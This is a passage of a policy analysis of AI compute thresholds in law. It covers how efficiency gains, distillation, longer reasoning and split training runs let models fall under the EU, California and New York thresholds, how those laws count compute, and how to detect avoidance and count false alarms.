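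The access effect produces misses in an absolute target class. To see how many, suppose that the number of models trained with at least a given amount of compute triples each time that amount falls tenfold. Epoch's mid-2025 counts roughly fit this ratio, with 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 above 10^25. Suppose also that a dangerous capability initially requires exactly the legal threshold of compute, and that every model with enough compute has it. The rule then starts with perfect sensitivity.

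| Years later | *g* = 2 | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 3 | 37% | 21% | 4% |

These percentages would be the same if every developer also used five times as much compute, because the numbers of dangerous models above and below the threshold would both roughly double. At the highest compute levels, sensitivity could fall faster than the table suggests, because there are fewer models there. Only two of Epoch's 33 models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. If a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP had come to need only 10^25, the American threshold would have caught two of the 33, or 6 percent.

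A relative target is different because the performance effect also improves the best models. If every developer adopts an improvement, their ranking stays the same. If the largest developer also keeps increasing its compute, the frontier moves further above a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

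Relative misses therefore require unequal efficiency. If the leading model uses *F* FLOP, a rival below the line *L* can match it only by being more than *F*/*L* times as efficient. With *F* at 10^27 and *L* at 10^26, the rival needs a tenfold advantage. After another year of fivefold growth in *F*, it would need a fiftyfold one. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between developers' models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency, so a tenfold advantage is plausible and a fiftyfold one would be exceptional. The Claude models below the American line are examples of relative misses. Such misses would become rarer if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, but the few public figures for 2026 suggest slower growth.

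Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes everyone shares in each improvement, whereas leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret, which slows the access effect. Open release or theft of a model's parameters spreads capability faster, because nobody has to repeat the training. The leader's advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling. Once a model can do everything that a particular attack requires, a better model adds nothing, and smaller developers catch up. In areas where attack is easier than defence, such as parts of biotechnology, the leader's stronger model may not help defenders much either. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

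### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". In the classic form, the student learns to reproduce the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 4 percent, the student learns more from that than from a text that says "Paris". A developer without access to the teacher's internals can instead train the student on the teacher's written answers as ordinary text. With a reasoning model, those answers may include long worked solutions, so the student can learn steps that the teacher found through a great deal of trial and error.

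According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early success in distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. DistilBERT is small by today's standards, so DeepSeek's experiment with R1 in January 2025 is more relevant. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples and trained several existing open-weight models on them. The table compares four of these students, all from the Qwen 2.5 family, with their teacher. The compute totals use the usual formula and include the students' original training.

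| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Competition mathematics | Difficult science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 9 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 2 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student kept 87 percent of the teacher's mathematics score and 83 percent of its science score with about half the compute. Below that size, performance dropped quickly, and the smallest student scored not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on the science questions. The largest student used no less compute than R1, because R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that takes little compute to train for its size. These savings are much smaller than the thirty- or fortyfold reduction often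 quoted for DistilBERT.

The distillation step alone, however, took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, distilling the largest student took about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.05 percent of the compute used for its original training. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. That version scored 47 percent in mathematics, against 73 percent for the distilled one. Anyone who already has a decent open-weight model can therefore improve its reasoning considerably with very little compute, if a suitable teacher exists.

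Even 1,000 examples can be enough to teach a model a narrow skill. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained another Qwen model of 32 billion parameters on that many worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or roughly 10^19 FLOP. The student scored 57 percent on competition mathematics, against 45 for OpenAI's o1-preview, but only 60 percent on difficult science questions, against 73. Training on worked solutions teaches a way of reasoning more readily than it supplies missing knowledge. This matters for a screening rule meant to catch dangerous systems, because a narrow student may fail most tests of general ability and still pass the test for a dangerous skill if its developer chose the examples for that purpose.

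Distillation lowers the compute needed for a capability that some model already has, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not by itself produce a model more capable than the strongest existing teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found that ordinary training is usually the better use of compute when a developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student model. Distillation saves a lot of compute when the teacher already exists or serves many students.

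Distillation thus creates misses mainly when the target class is absolute, and it can do so soon after the teacher's release, without years of algorithmic progress. A rule that catches the teacher may miss every student. Under a relative target, most students fall outside the class because they are weaker than their teachers. The exception arises when a company keeps its strongest model private and distils it into the one it sells, since that student could match or beat every other model on the market. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI made o3 partly this way, with GPT-4.5 as the teacher, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

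Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report in *Beyond FLOPs* that an Arizona bill, HB 4098, covers models distilled from models above its compute and cost thresholds, as New York's RAISE Act did before it was amended. Without such a provision, a distilled model's tier depends on whether the law adds the teacher's compute to the student's total.

### Longer reasoning in place of longer training

A model can also make up for less training by using more compute when it answers, which does not add to its training compute. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, check its own work, or make many attempts and keep the best.

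If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time therefore has an 87 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This helps only someone who can recognise a success. An attacker looking for a flaw in software can run each candidate program and see whether it breaks in. Someone trying to follow a biological protocol may need weeks of laboratory work to check an answer, and a wrong one could be costly. Substituting repeated attempts for training compute should therefore create more misses for cyber capabilities than for biological ones.

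A model can reason for longer without this kind of checking, but it has to learn to use the extra reasoning. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, as both Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues report. At that rate, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would perform on such tasks like an older type of model trained with 2 × 10^26, but its training compute would be well below the American threshold.

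A compute threshold misses only part of that gain. Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which itself uses training compute. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* says that for o3 the company increased both training compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude. California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute used for reasoning at the time of use. The effects of the two are hard to separate in the published results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The models had about the same loss after their main training runs, but o3 had a capability score of 149 and GPT-4o had 127, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would treat these models alike, while a limit on total training compute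 would at least count the extra training.

The rise of reasoning models coincided with faster progress in AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Developers also expanded reinforcement learning in the same period, so the acceleration does not measure how much training compute can be replaced by reasoning at the time of use.

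In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that a model below a threshold could reach the level of models above it by using extra compute at deployment. He also considers how developers could use inference compute internally, by having a model reason at length and then training a successor on the results. The successor's parameters then contain the ability, so it needs no extra compute when used. Ord considers the consequences of this internal use harder to predict, and they could range from a revival of ordinary scaling to models that improve one another in a loop. For a screening rule, it works like distillation, with the company's own model, reasoning at length, as the teacher.

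In January 2025, Caputo made a related argument in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, citing evidence that the returns from larger pretraining runs might be running out. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 are evidence against that premise. The argument about substitution does not depend on it, though, because a developer may add reasoning to a model whether or not larger training runs still bring gains.

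A developer pays for training once, while a user pays for reasoning on every task, but the reasoning for one task costs little compared with training. Running a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A thousand times as much, 10^19 FLOP, is still only a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP training run, and an H100 chip working at a tenth of its peak speed would get through it in about 28 hours. Ordinary users won't pay for that on every question, but an attacker with a single valuable target might. Prices are also falling quickly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of capability, although cheaper hardware and distillation account for part of that.

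Diminishing returns are a more serious limit. Muennighoff and colleagues made their *s1* student model reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" when it tried to end its answer. Its mathematics score rose from 50 to 57 percent and then levelled off. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computing per task used in their training from newer ones that keep improving well beyond it. Tillman expects developers to get better at building the newer kind. If he is right, a danger evaluation at an ordinary computing budget will understate what a well-funded user can do, and a regulator will record some dangerous models as harmless.

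Under an absolute target, a model below the threshold that fails a danger evaluation with $10 of computing per task becomes a miss if it passes with $10,000. A relative target is less affected because the leading models can also use more computing per task. The ranking can still change if a smaller model gains more from the extra computing or if the leading models already get the maximum score on the test.

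### Why the savings should not be multiplied

The published estimates for the three mechanisms overlap, so multiplying them would count some gains twice. Epoch's guess of tenfold a year includes later training, and several faster estimates rely partly on capability scores from reasoning models, which compute for longer when they answer. Researchers usually count only the student's compute for a distilled model, so including such models in the data makes the teacher's contribution look like an advance in algorithms.

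Suppose a dangerous capability took 2 × 10^27 FLOP two years ago. An analyst who uses a rate for the main training run alone, threefold a year, might reasonably add a factor of 10 for reasoning and 2 for distillation. The required compute then falls 180-fold, to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Another analyst might use only the broader rate of tenfold a year, which gives 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are above the European line, so the European rule would still catch a typical model with this capability. Adding the same two factors to the broader rate would count them twice and put the requirement at 10^24 FLOP, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the European line had already failed.

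## Splitting training runs, and the counting rules that answer it

Better methods, distillation and longer reasoning lower a model's training compute regardless of the law. A developer that knows the law may also respond by training with less compute than it would have liked, which reduces capability somewhat, or by arranging the work so that no single total reaches the threshold, which may not reduce capability at all. How well the second response works depends on which compute the law counts together and across which companies.

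### Later training by the same developer

Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and months later trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. Each run is below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP when counted separately, but the model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above it.

The older American texts handled this case poorly. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that Executive Order 14110 did not say whether later training counted. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would apparently have counted it only if the starting model already exceeded the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting later training once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. SB 53 goes further and, in the wording the California Department of Technology reproduces, counts "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement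 learning, or other material modifications".

| Counting rule | Total for the example | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| 15 percent rule (proposed) | 1.1 × 10^26, since the second stage is 57% of the first | Yes |
| SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos used, a model's loss varied by about 1 percent by chance, so they treated a 2 percent drop as the smallest reliable improvement. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15, a 2 percent drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the compute. They wanted an exemption because fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, and Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions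 of Llama.

Pistillo and Villalobos's exemption would affect few models, because only a model that started between 8.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP could cross the threshold through exempt training. Their premise that small amounts of later training add little ability is more doubtful, since they cite a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. SB 53's rule is simpler, and a developer that already tracks its main run can add the smaller stages with almost no extra work.

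European law also adds training runs together, but its threshold is a tenth as large, so runs of 7 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^24 operations cross it with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model, even under a new product name. The provider must estimate the total before the run starts and keep tracking it, because later training may take the model over the threshold after release.

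Without counting rules, splitting training runs would do limited harm. If every developer could split its total compute into two equal runs, the effective threshold would double, which would do the same harm as a twofold gain in efficiency. In the earlier calculation, that gain cut sensitivity from 100 to 72 percent. Counting rules can prevent the loss caused by splitting, but they can't prevent the loss caused by efficiency gains.

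### Further training by another company

Compute is harder to count when a second company does the later training. If the original compute counted toward every modified copy, thousands of small firms would be classed as providers of large models. But ignoring it would let two companies split the training of a model and avoid a rule that would have caught either of them training it alone.

Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, stresses that the rule never applies to the original provider. In the European version of the example, a third of 7 × 10^24 is 2.3 × 10^24, so a second company that adds 4 × 10^24 becomes a provider. Because the guidelines also count the compute behind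 any weights a model inherits, the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the law presumes systemic risk.

The one-third rule leaves a gap just below the 10^25 FLOP line. If the first company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the second adds 2 × 10^24, the total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but the addition is only 22 percent of the original. The second company is not a provider under the rule, and the first never trained past the line. This can happen whenever the original run uses between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. However, the rule is only an indication. The legal question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission can still designate the model.

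If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the rule instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The lower figure can produce false alarms. A company that spends 5 × 10^22 FLOP modifying a model trained with an undisclosed 7 × 10^24 becomes a provider after adding only 0.7 percent to the compute. Its duties cover only the modification, which limits the effect of the error. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for now.

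Under California's definitions, splitting a training run can leave no company with the duties that fall on frontier developers. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. If one company uses 7 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated one adds 4 × 10^25, the finished model may well count as a frontier model, but neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer. The same wording protects a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a very large model, which is presumably why the drafters chose it.

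California adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a company cannot escape the $500 million test by training through a subsidiary with no sales. But the definition of a frontier developer does not mention affiliates, so a court would have to decide whether two subsidiaries that each did part of the training are one "person". The Department of Technology could recommend extending the affiliate clause to cover compute as well as revenue.

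The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would add up both spending and revenue across affiliates. Its first tier of large developers would cover those with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months. That would include a well-funded laboratory that sells little, which California's test misses. The bill's compute test, like California's, applies to the developer alone.

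The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider, and a company that has a contractor build its model is also the provider. Spreading a run over several data centres does not change any of these totals. Doing so mattered more under the 2023 executive order, which also imposed reporting duties on large computing clusters. Harned warned in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that training across distant sites might avoid those duties. Today, spreading a run mainly makes it harder for outsiders to verify a developer's total.

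### Merged models and generated data

Developers can combine the weights of several trained models into one. For example, a developer might train a shared base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, split it into two branches, and train each with another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP before merging them.

| Method | Total for the merged model |
|---|---|
| Largest constituent only | 8.5 × 10^25 |
| Shared base once, plus each branch | 1.1 × 10^26 |
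| Both constituents in full | 1.7 × 10^26 |

Erben and colleagues, in their accounting framework for the Commission's research centre, recommend the middle method, which counts every operation once. When a developer combines existing models into a mixture of experts, however, they would count only the largest, because combining models usually adds less ability than their total compute suggests. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, not 10^26. They acknowledge that developers could use this exception to hide compute and would reconsider it if they did, but saw no evidence that such exploitation would become common. The Commission's guidelines are stricter and include the compute used to produce the combined weights. California's text mentions modifications to "a preceding foundation model" and leaves open what to do when there are two.

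None of these methods covers separate models that merely work together. Harned describes a system of six open models that beat GPT-4o on a test of chatbot answers, though each model was below 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would not add up the compute of such models, because combining them creates no new weights and an ensemble rarely has abilities that all its members lack. A better score for chatbot answers is only weak evidence that the system has such an ability.

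Counting the compute used to generate training data can change a total far more than merging does. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, produced each training move by searching through possible continuations. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and the learning step about 10^11, so the total is about 540 times larger if the search counts. Erben and colleagues would count it, because the moves depended on the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training another program. They would leave out reusable synthetic data because it resembles any other dataset.

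The Commission instead counts compute spent generating data unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes compute spent on rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. California's definition mentions reinforcement learning but does not specify whether compute spent on the model's own attempts at a task counts toward the total.

Even when it is settled which compute counts, a developer near the threshold may be able to choose between totals. It can estimate compute by multiplying parameters by tokens or from chips and hours, and across 23 models the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider with estimates of 8.6 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 could in good faith report the lower one and stay under the European threshold. Erben and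 colleagues would require providers to report both figures and use their geometric mean, here 1.02 × 10^25.

### Distilled models and the clause New York dropped

A distilled model's own training compute may be a poor guide to where its ability came from. New York's original RAISE Act addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025).

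The clause covered fewer models than its wording suggests. The New York State Senate's original text defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run. Harned cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 FLOP cost $70 million to $100 million, so $5 million bought roughly 5 to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Distilling the largest of DeepSeek's R1 students took about 1.6 × 10^21, thousands of times less. The clause would have covered a large company that distilled its strongest model into another big one for sale, but not a student like DeepSeek's, made by briefly training an existing open-weight model.

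The amended law of March 2026 lacks the clause but still covers the teacher model if it exceeded 10^26 operations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that a large developer must also send the regulator regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. But whether the law covers the student model now depends only on the student's own compute, even if it is the only one of the two that the public can use.

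When a provider distills a model, European rules require it to count the computing the teacher used to write non-public training data, but not the larger amount used to train the teacher. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, which is 2 percent of the European threshold. Harned pointed out that a company might also keep the teacher off the European market. The guidelines treat a model as marketed if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service, but it is unsettled whether writing a student's training data qualifies.

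Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. One resembles New York's clause without the cost floor. It would cover any student model whose teacher was above the line, including students too weak to be dangerous. The other would lower the line tenfold for reused models. That reduction is too large for many of them, since distillation saved at most 60 percent of the compute in one comparison the paper plots. With that saving, a student trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP performs like an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25, yet the rule would flag only the student. New York's approach seems a better starting point, with either a lower cost floor or a capability test in its place.

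### Looking for a cluster below the line

The number of models should change smoothly across a threshold unless developers avoid it, in which case there will be too many models just below it and too few just above. The economist Justin McCrary turned this idea into a formal density test in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2008).

A simpler version compares the number of models between half the threshold and the threshold with the number between the threshold and twice the threshold. Smaller models are more common, so the two counts would differ even without avoidance. If the number of models triples for each tenfold fall in compute, the lower band should hold 2^0.477, or 1.39, times as many models as the upper one, which is 58 percent of the total across both bands. The test is whether the real share exceeds 58 percent by more than chance would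 explain.

| Share of upper-band models that move below the line | Share then below | Models needed in the two bands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | |
| One in ten | 62% | About 850 |
| A quarter | 69% | About 130 |
| Half | 79% | About 30 |
| All | 100% | 6 |

The last column gives the number of models needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting avoidance, with a 5 percent risk of reporting avoidance when there is none. For the American line, the conservative and median forecasts of 10 and 30 models above 10^26 FLOP imply only about 7 and 20 models, respectively, in the two bands. A test now could detect avoidance only if most developers near the line practised it. Detection is more feasible at the European line, where Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028 would put roughly 70 to 200 models in the bands, enough to detect avoidance by between a fifth and two fifths of developers.

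The analyst would need the developers' own figures, because even Epoch AI's best outside estimates are accurate only to within a factor of 3. That margin is wider than either band and would spread any cluster across both sides of the threshold. The Commission can request technical documentation from most providers of general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP. American regulators have no comparable source for models below their threshold, though New York's new office has broad rulemaking power and may be able to ask covered companies for the compute totals of their smaller models.

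A cluster of training runs just below a threshold would not prove avoidance, because several companies might rent the same amount of hardware for the same number of weeks, or start from the same popular base model. An analyst should check whether the cluster appeared only after the law was announced, and whether similar clusters exist at amounts of compute that have no legal significance.

The test also misses the case that opened this section, because a developer that reported 7 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 separately would add nothing to a cluster just under 10^26. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but understating 1.1 × 10^26 as 7 × 10^25 changes the figure by a factor of only 1.6. Mertens and colleagues measured much larger differences in efficiency, which would easily hide a change of that size. A record of the earlier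 models each new model was built from, with a running total of compute, would reveal a split much more reliably than statistics could.

### How strong the incentive is

Avoidance of other legal thresholds is well documented. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), found far more firms just below that size than just above it and estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), traced much of this cluster to firms that understated their headcount. A cluster of AI models just under a threshold could likewise reflect smaller training runs or understated compute, and a regulator would need logs to tell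 which.

American mergers are a closer parallel because the parties can partly choose the number to which the legal threshold applies. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the value that triggers antitrust review. These deals tended to have contract terms that left room to assign a lower price. Detecting an excess of that size among AI models, with no matching gap above the threshold, would take about 235 models in the two bands.

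In AI, a developer that actually shrinks a run loses more progress the further above the line the run would have been. At the rate Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, cutting a run from 10^27 to just under 10^26 FLOP loses more than eight months of frontier progress. Cutting it from 2 × 10^26 loses two and a half months, and cutting it from 1.1 × 10^26 loses about 11 days. A company competing for the lead is unlikely to give up eight months to avoid a transparency report, but one whose run would have been slightly over the line gives up almost nothing.

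Splitting a run to stay under the line also brings only a modest benefit. California's penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, about 1 percent of the estimated cost Clark gave for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A company with another model above the line remains a covered developer and avoids only the duties attached to the smaller model. In the United States, the incentive is strongest for a company with more than $500 million in revenue whose largest model would be barely over the line, and there cannot be many such companies. European duties are heavier and the fines larger, so avoidance is more likely there, although a company caught miscounting risks the same fines.

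No public evidence shows that an AI developer has split or shrunk a training run to stay below a legal threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos describe loopholes that developers could use but do not name any that have. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are weak evidence of avoidance, because Anthropic disclosed them itself and McCandlish attributed them to efficient training while arguing for a lower threshold. Still, the lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because the first American law took effect only in January 2026 and outsiders rarely see the figures that would reveal a split.

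The nearest documented case is Nvidia's response to US export controls on chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate cut from 600 to 400. These sales were legal, and the A800 kept the A100's full computing speed. A year later the government dropped the data-rate test and restricted the A800 as well. Officials could not tighten a compute threshold this way under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the bill lets them raise its thresholds but not lower them.

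## Counting false alarms and their cost

Lowering a compute threshold catches some of the risky models it had missed, but it also flags harmless ones, whose developers must then meet requirements meant for riskier models. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms it adds and how much of a burden each one creates.

### Why a rule flags harmless models

Some developers use compute inefficiently. Given the 41-fold gap in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues measured, a developer could use 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold, to train a model no better than one that a more efficient rival trains with 10^25 FLOP.

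Other models are large but narrow. A video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could fall under the European presumption of systemic risk, although it would not help anyone build a weapon. The American laws cover only foundation models, so they exclude the narrowest models.

A model can also become a false alarm as it ages. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, in which efficiency doubles every 16 months, and this gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At either rate, GPT-4 is far behind the frontier, but its training compute will always exceed the European threshold.

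The number of false alarms depends on when the analyst judges each model. Suppose a rule flags a model that is on sale for three years but at the frontier only for the first. An analyst who judges it once, at release, counts a correct flag, while one who checks each year whether it is still at the frontier counts a false alarm in the second and third years. The yearly count suits European law better, because a provider's duties last as long as the model is on the market. California's main duty for a single model is a report at release, so a developer has less to do there as the model ages.

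### Estimating the number at each line

An analyst can calculate a minimum number of false alarms for the frontier target without testing any models. Erben and colleagues would aim the upper tier at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If the target class has 20 members and a rule flags more than 20 models, the number of false alarms is at least the number flagged minus 20.

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Fewest false alarms | Models above 10^26 | Fewest false alarms |
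|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 (Epoch's count) | 33 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| End of 2028 (Kumar and Manning's forecast) | 103 to 306 | 83 to 286 | 45 to 148 | 25 to 128 |

These are minimums because they assume that as many of the 20 as possible are above the line. McCandlish's statement about Claude makes that assumption doubtful at 10^26. If five of the 20 were below 10^26, the last figure would rise to between 30 and 133.

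The danger target has no such ceiling, so someone has to test models to count false alarms. This is easier than searching for misses because the regulator knows which models it has flagged. Suppose the rule flags 60 models, testers examine a random 20, and 12 are harmless. The estimate is 36 false alarms among the 60, with a 95 percent range of roughly 23 to 47. That range is slightly too wide because the testers have already examined a third of the flagged models.

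A legislator considering moving the line needs the figures for the models between the old and new lines. In the earlier example of ten invented models, lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP adds E, F and G. Under the danger target, E and F are new catches and G is a false alarm, so precision rises from 2/4 to 4/7. Under the frontier target, only E is a new catch, so precision falls from 3/4 to 4/7. Two people who agree about every model can therefore disagree about whether the lower line is better targeted, because they are using different targets.

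### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower line for American law in its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. The duties would cover four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that the threshold is about a hundred times below the leading models, and that small developers would find the costs harder to absorb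 than rich laboratories would, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Four days later McCandlish defended the lower threshold, saying he expected it to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

Sacks's objection depends on whether the proposal exempts small companies, and the June framework exempts them. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

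The leaked bill is less certain to have the same condition. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language." He also said that the draft leaves out some of what the company wants. A matching exemption is still likely, since safety advocates attacked the draft as too gentle on developers, and dropping the exemption would have made it harsher.

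The exemption matters a great deal because many start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs $7 million to $10 million at Jack Clark's estimate of $70 million to $100 million for 10^26. Sacks would be right about the reach of the compute line if it were the only test. With the size condition, a start-up with little revenue that spends $50 million a year on research stays outside the rule whatever it trains. It would have to spend 20 times as much to be covered.

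Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that he found it hard to imagine a start-up meeting a $500 million revenue test. WIRED wrote that a handful arguably could, now that building a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital. Such start-ups can pay for a compliance team.

The word "eventually" makes Sacks's claim more plausible, because AI revenue is growing and the framework adjusts only the $500 million figure for inflation. The framework also leaves open whether a company "develops" a model above the compute threshold when it fine-tunes someone else's. If inherited compute counted, a software company with $600 million in AI revenue would come under the rule by lightly tuning an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule could then cover much of Silicon Valley, though a clause like Europe's one-third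 rule would largely prevent this. The risk would be greater under the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) suggestion that a company's total spending on AI research or compute could trigger regulation, whatever models it has trained.

Sacks's factor of a hundred is accurate for the largest publicly known training run, which used nearly 10^27 FLOP. But several Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26, so 10^25 is within a factor of ten of them. Most models just above 10^25 are probably still well behind the frontier, but only danger evaluations of a fair sample of them could show whether they are also harmless.

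McCandlish's reply does not fully answer the point about cost. Anthropic may well have more models between the two thresholds than anyone else, and so more new paperwork in total, but a smaller company with one such model would spend a larger share of its budget on the paperwork. The revenue test answers Sacks better than McCandlish does. It does not help developers in Europe, where the threshold is already 10^25 and there is no revenue test, so Sacks's objection fits the European Act better than the proposal he was criticizing.

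### What a false alarm costs the developer

The cost of a duty depends on what the company was already doing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise existing practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had already adopted safety frameworks and similar reporting. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. SB 53 therefore probably adds little cost for the leading laboratories. A company that the rule flags by mistake is less likely to have a safety team, so a false alarm can cost it more than a correct flag costs a frontier laboratory.

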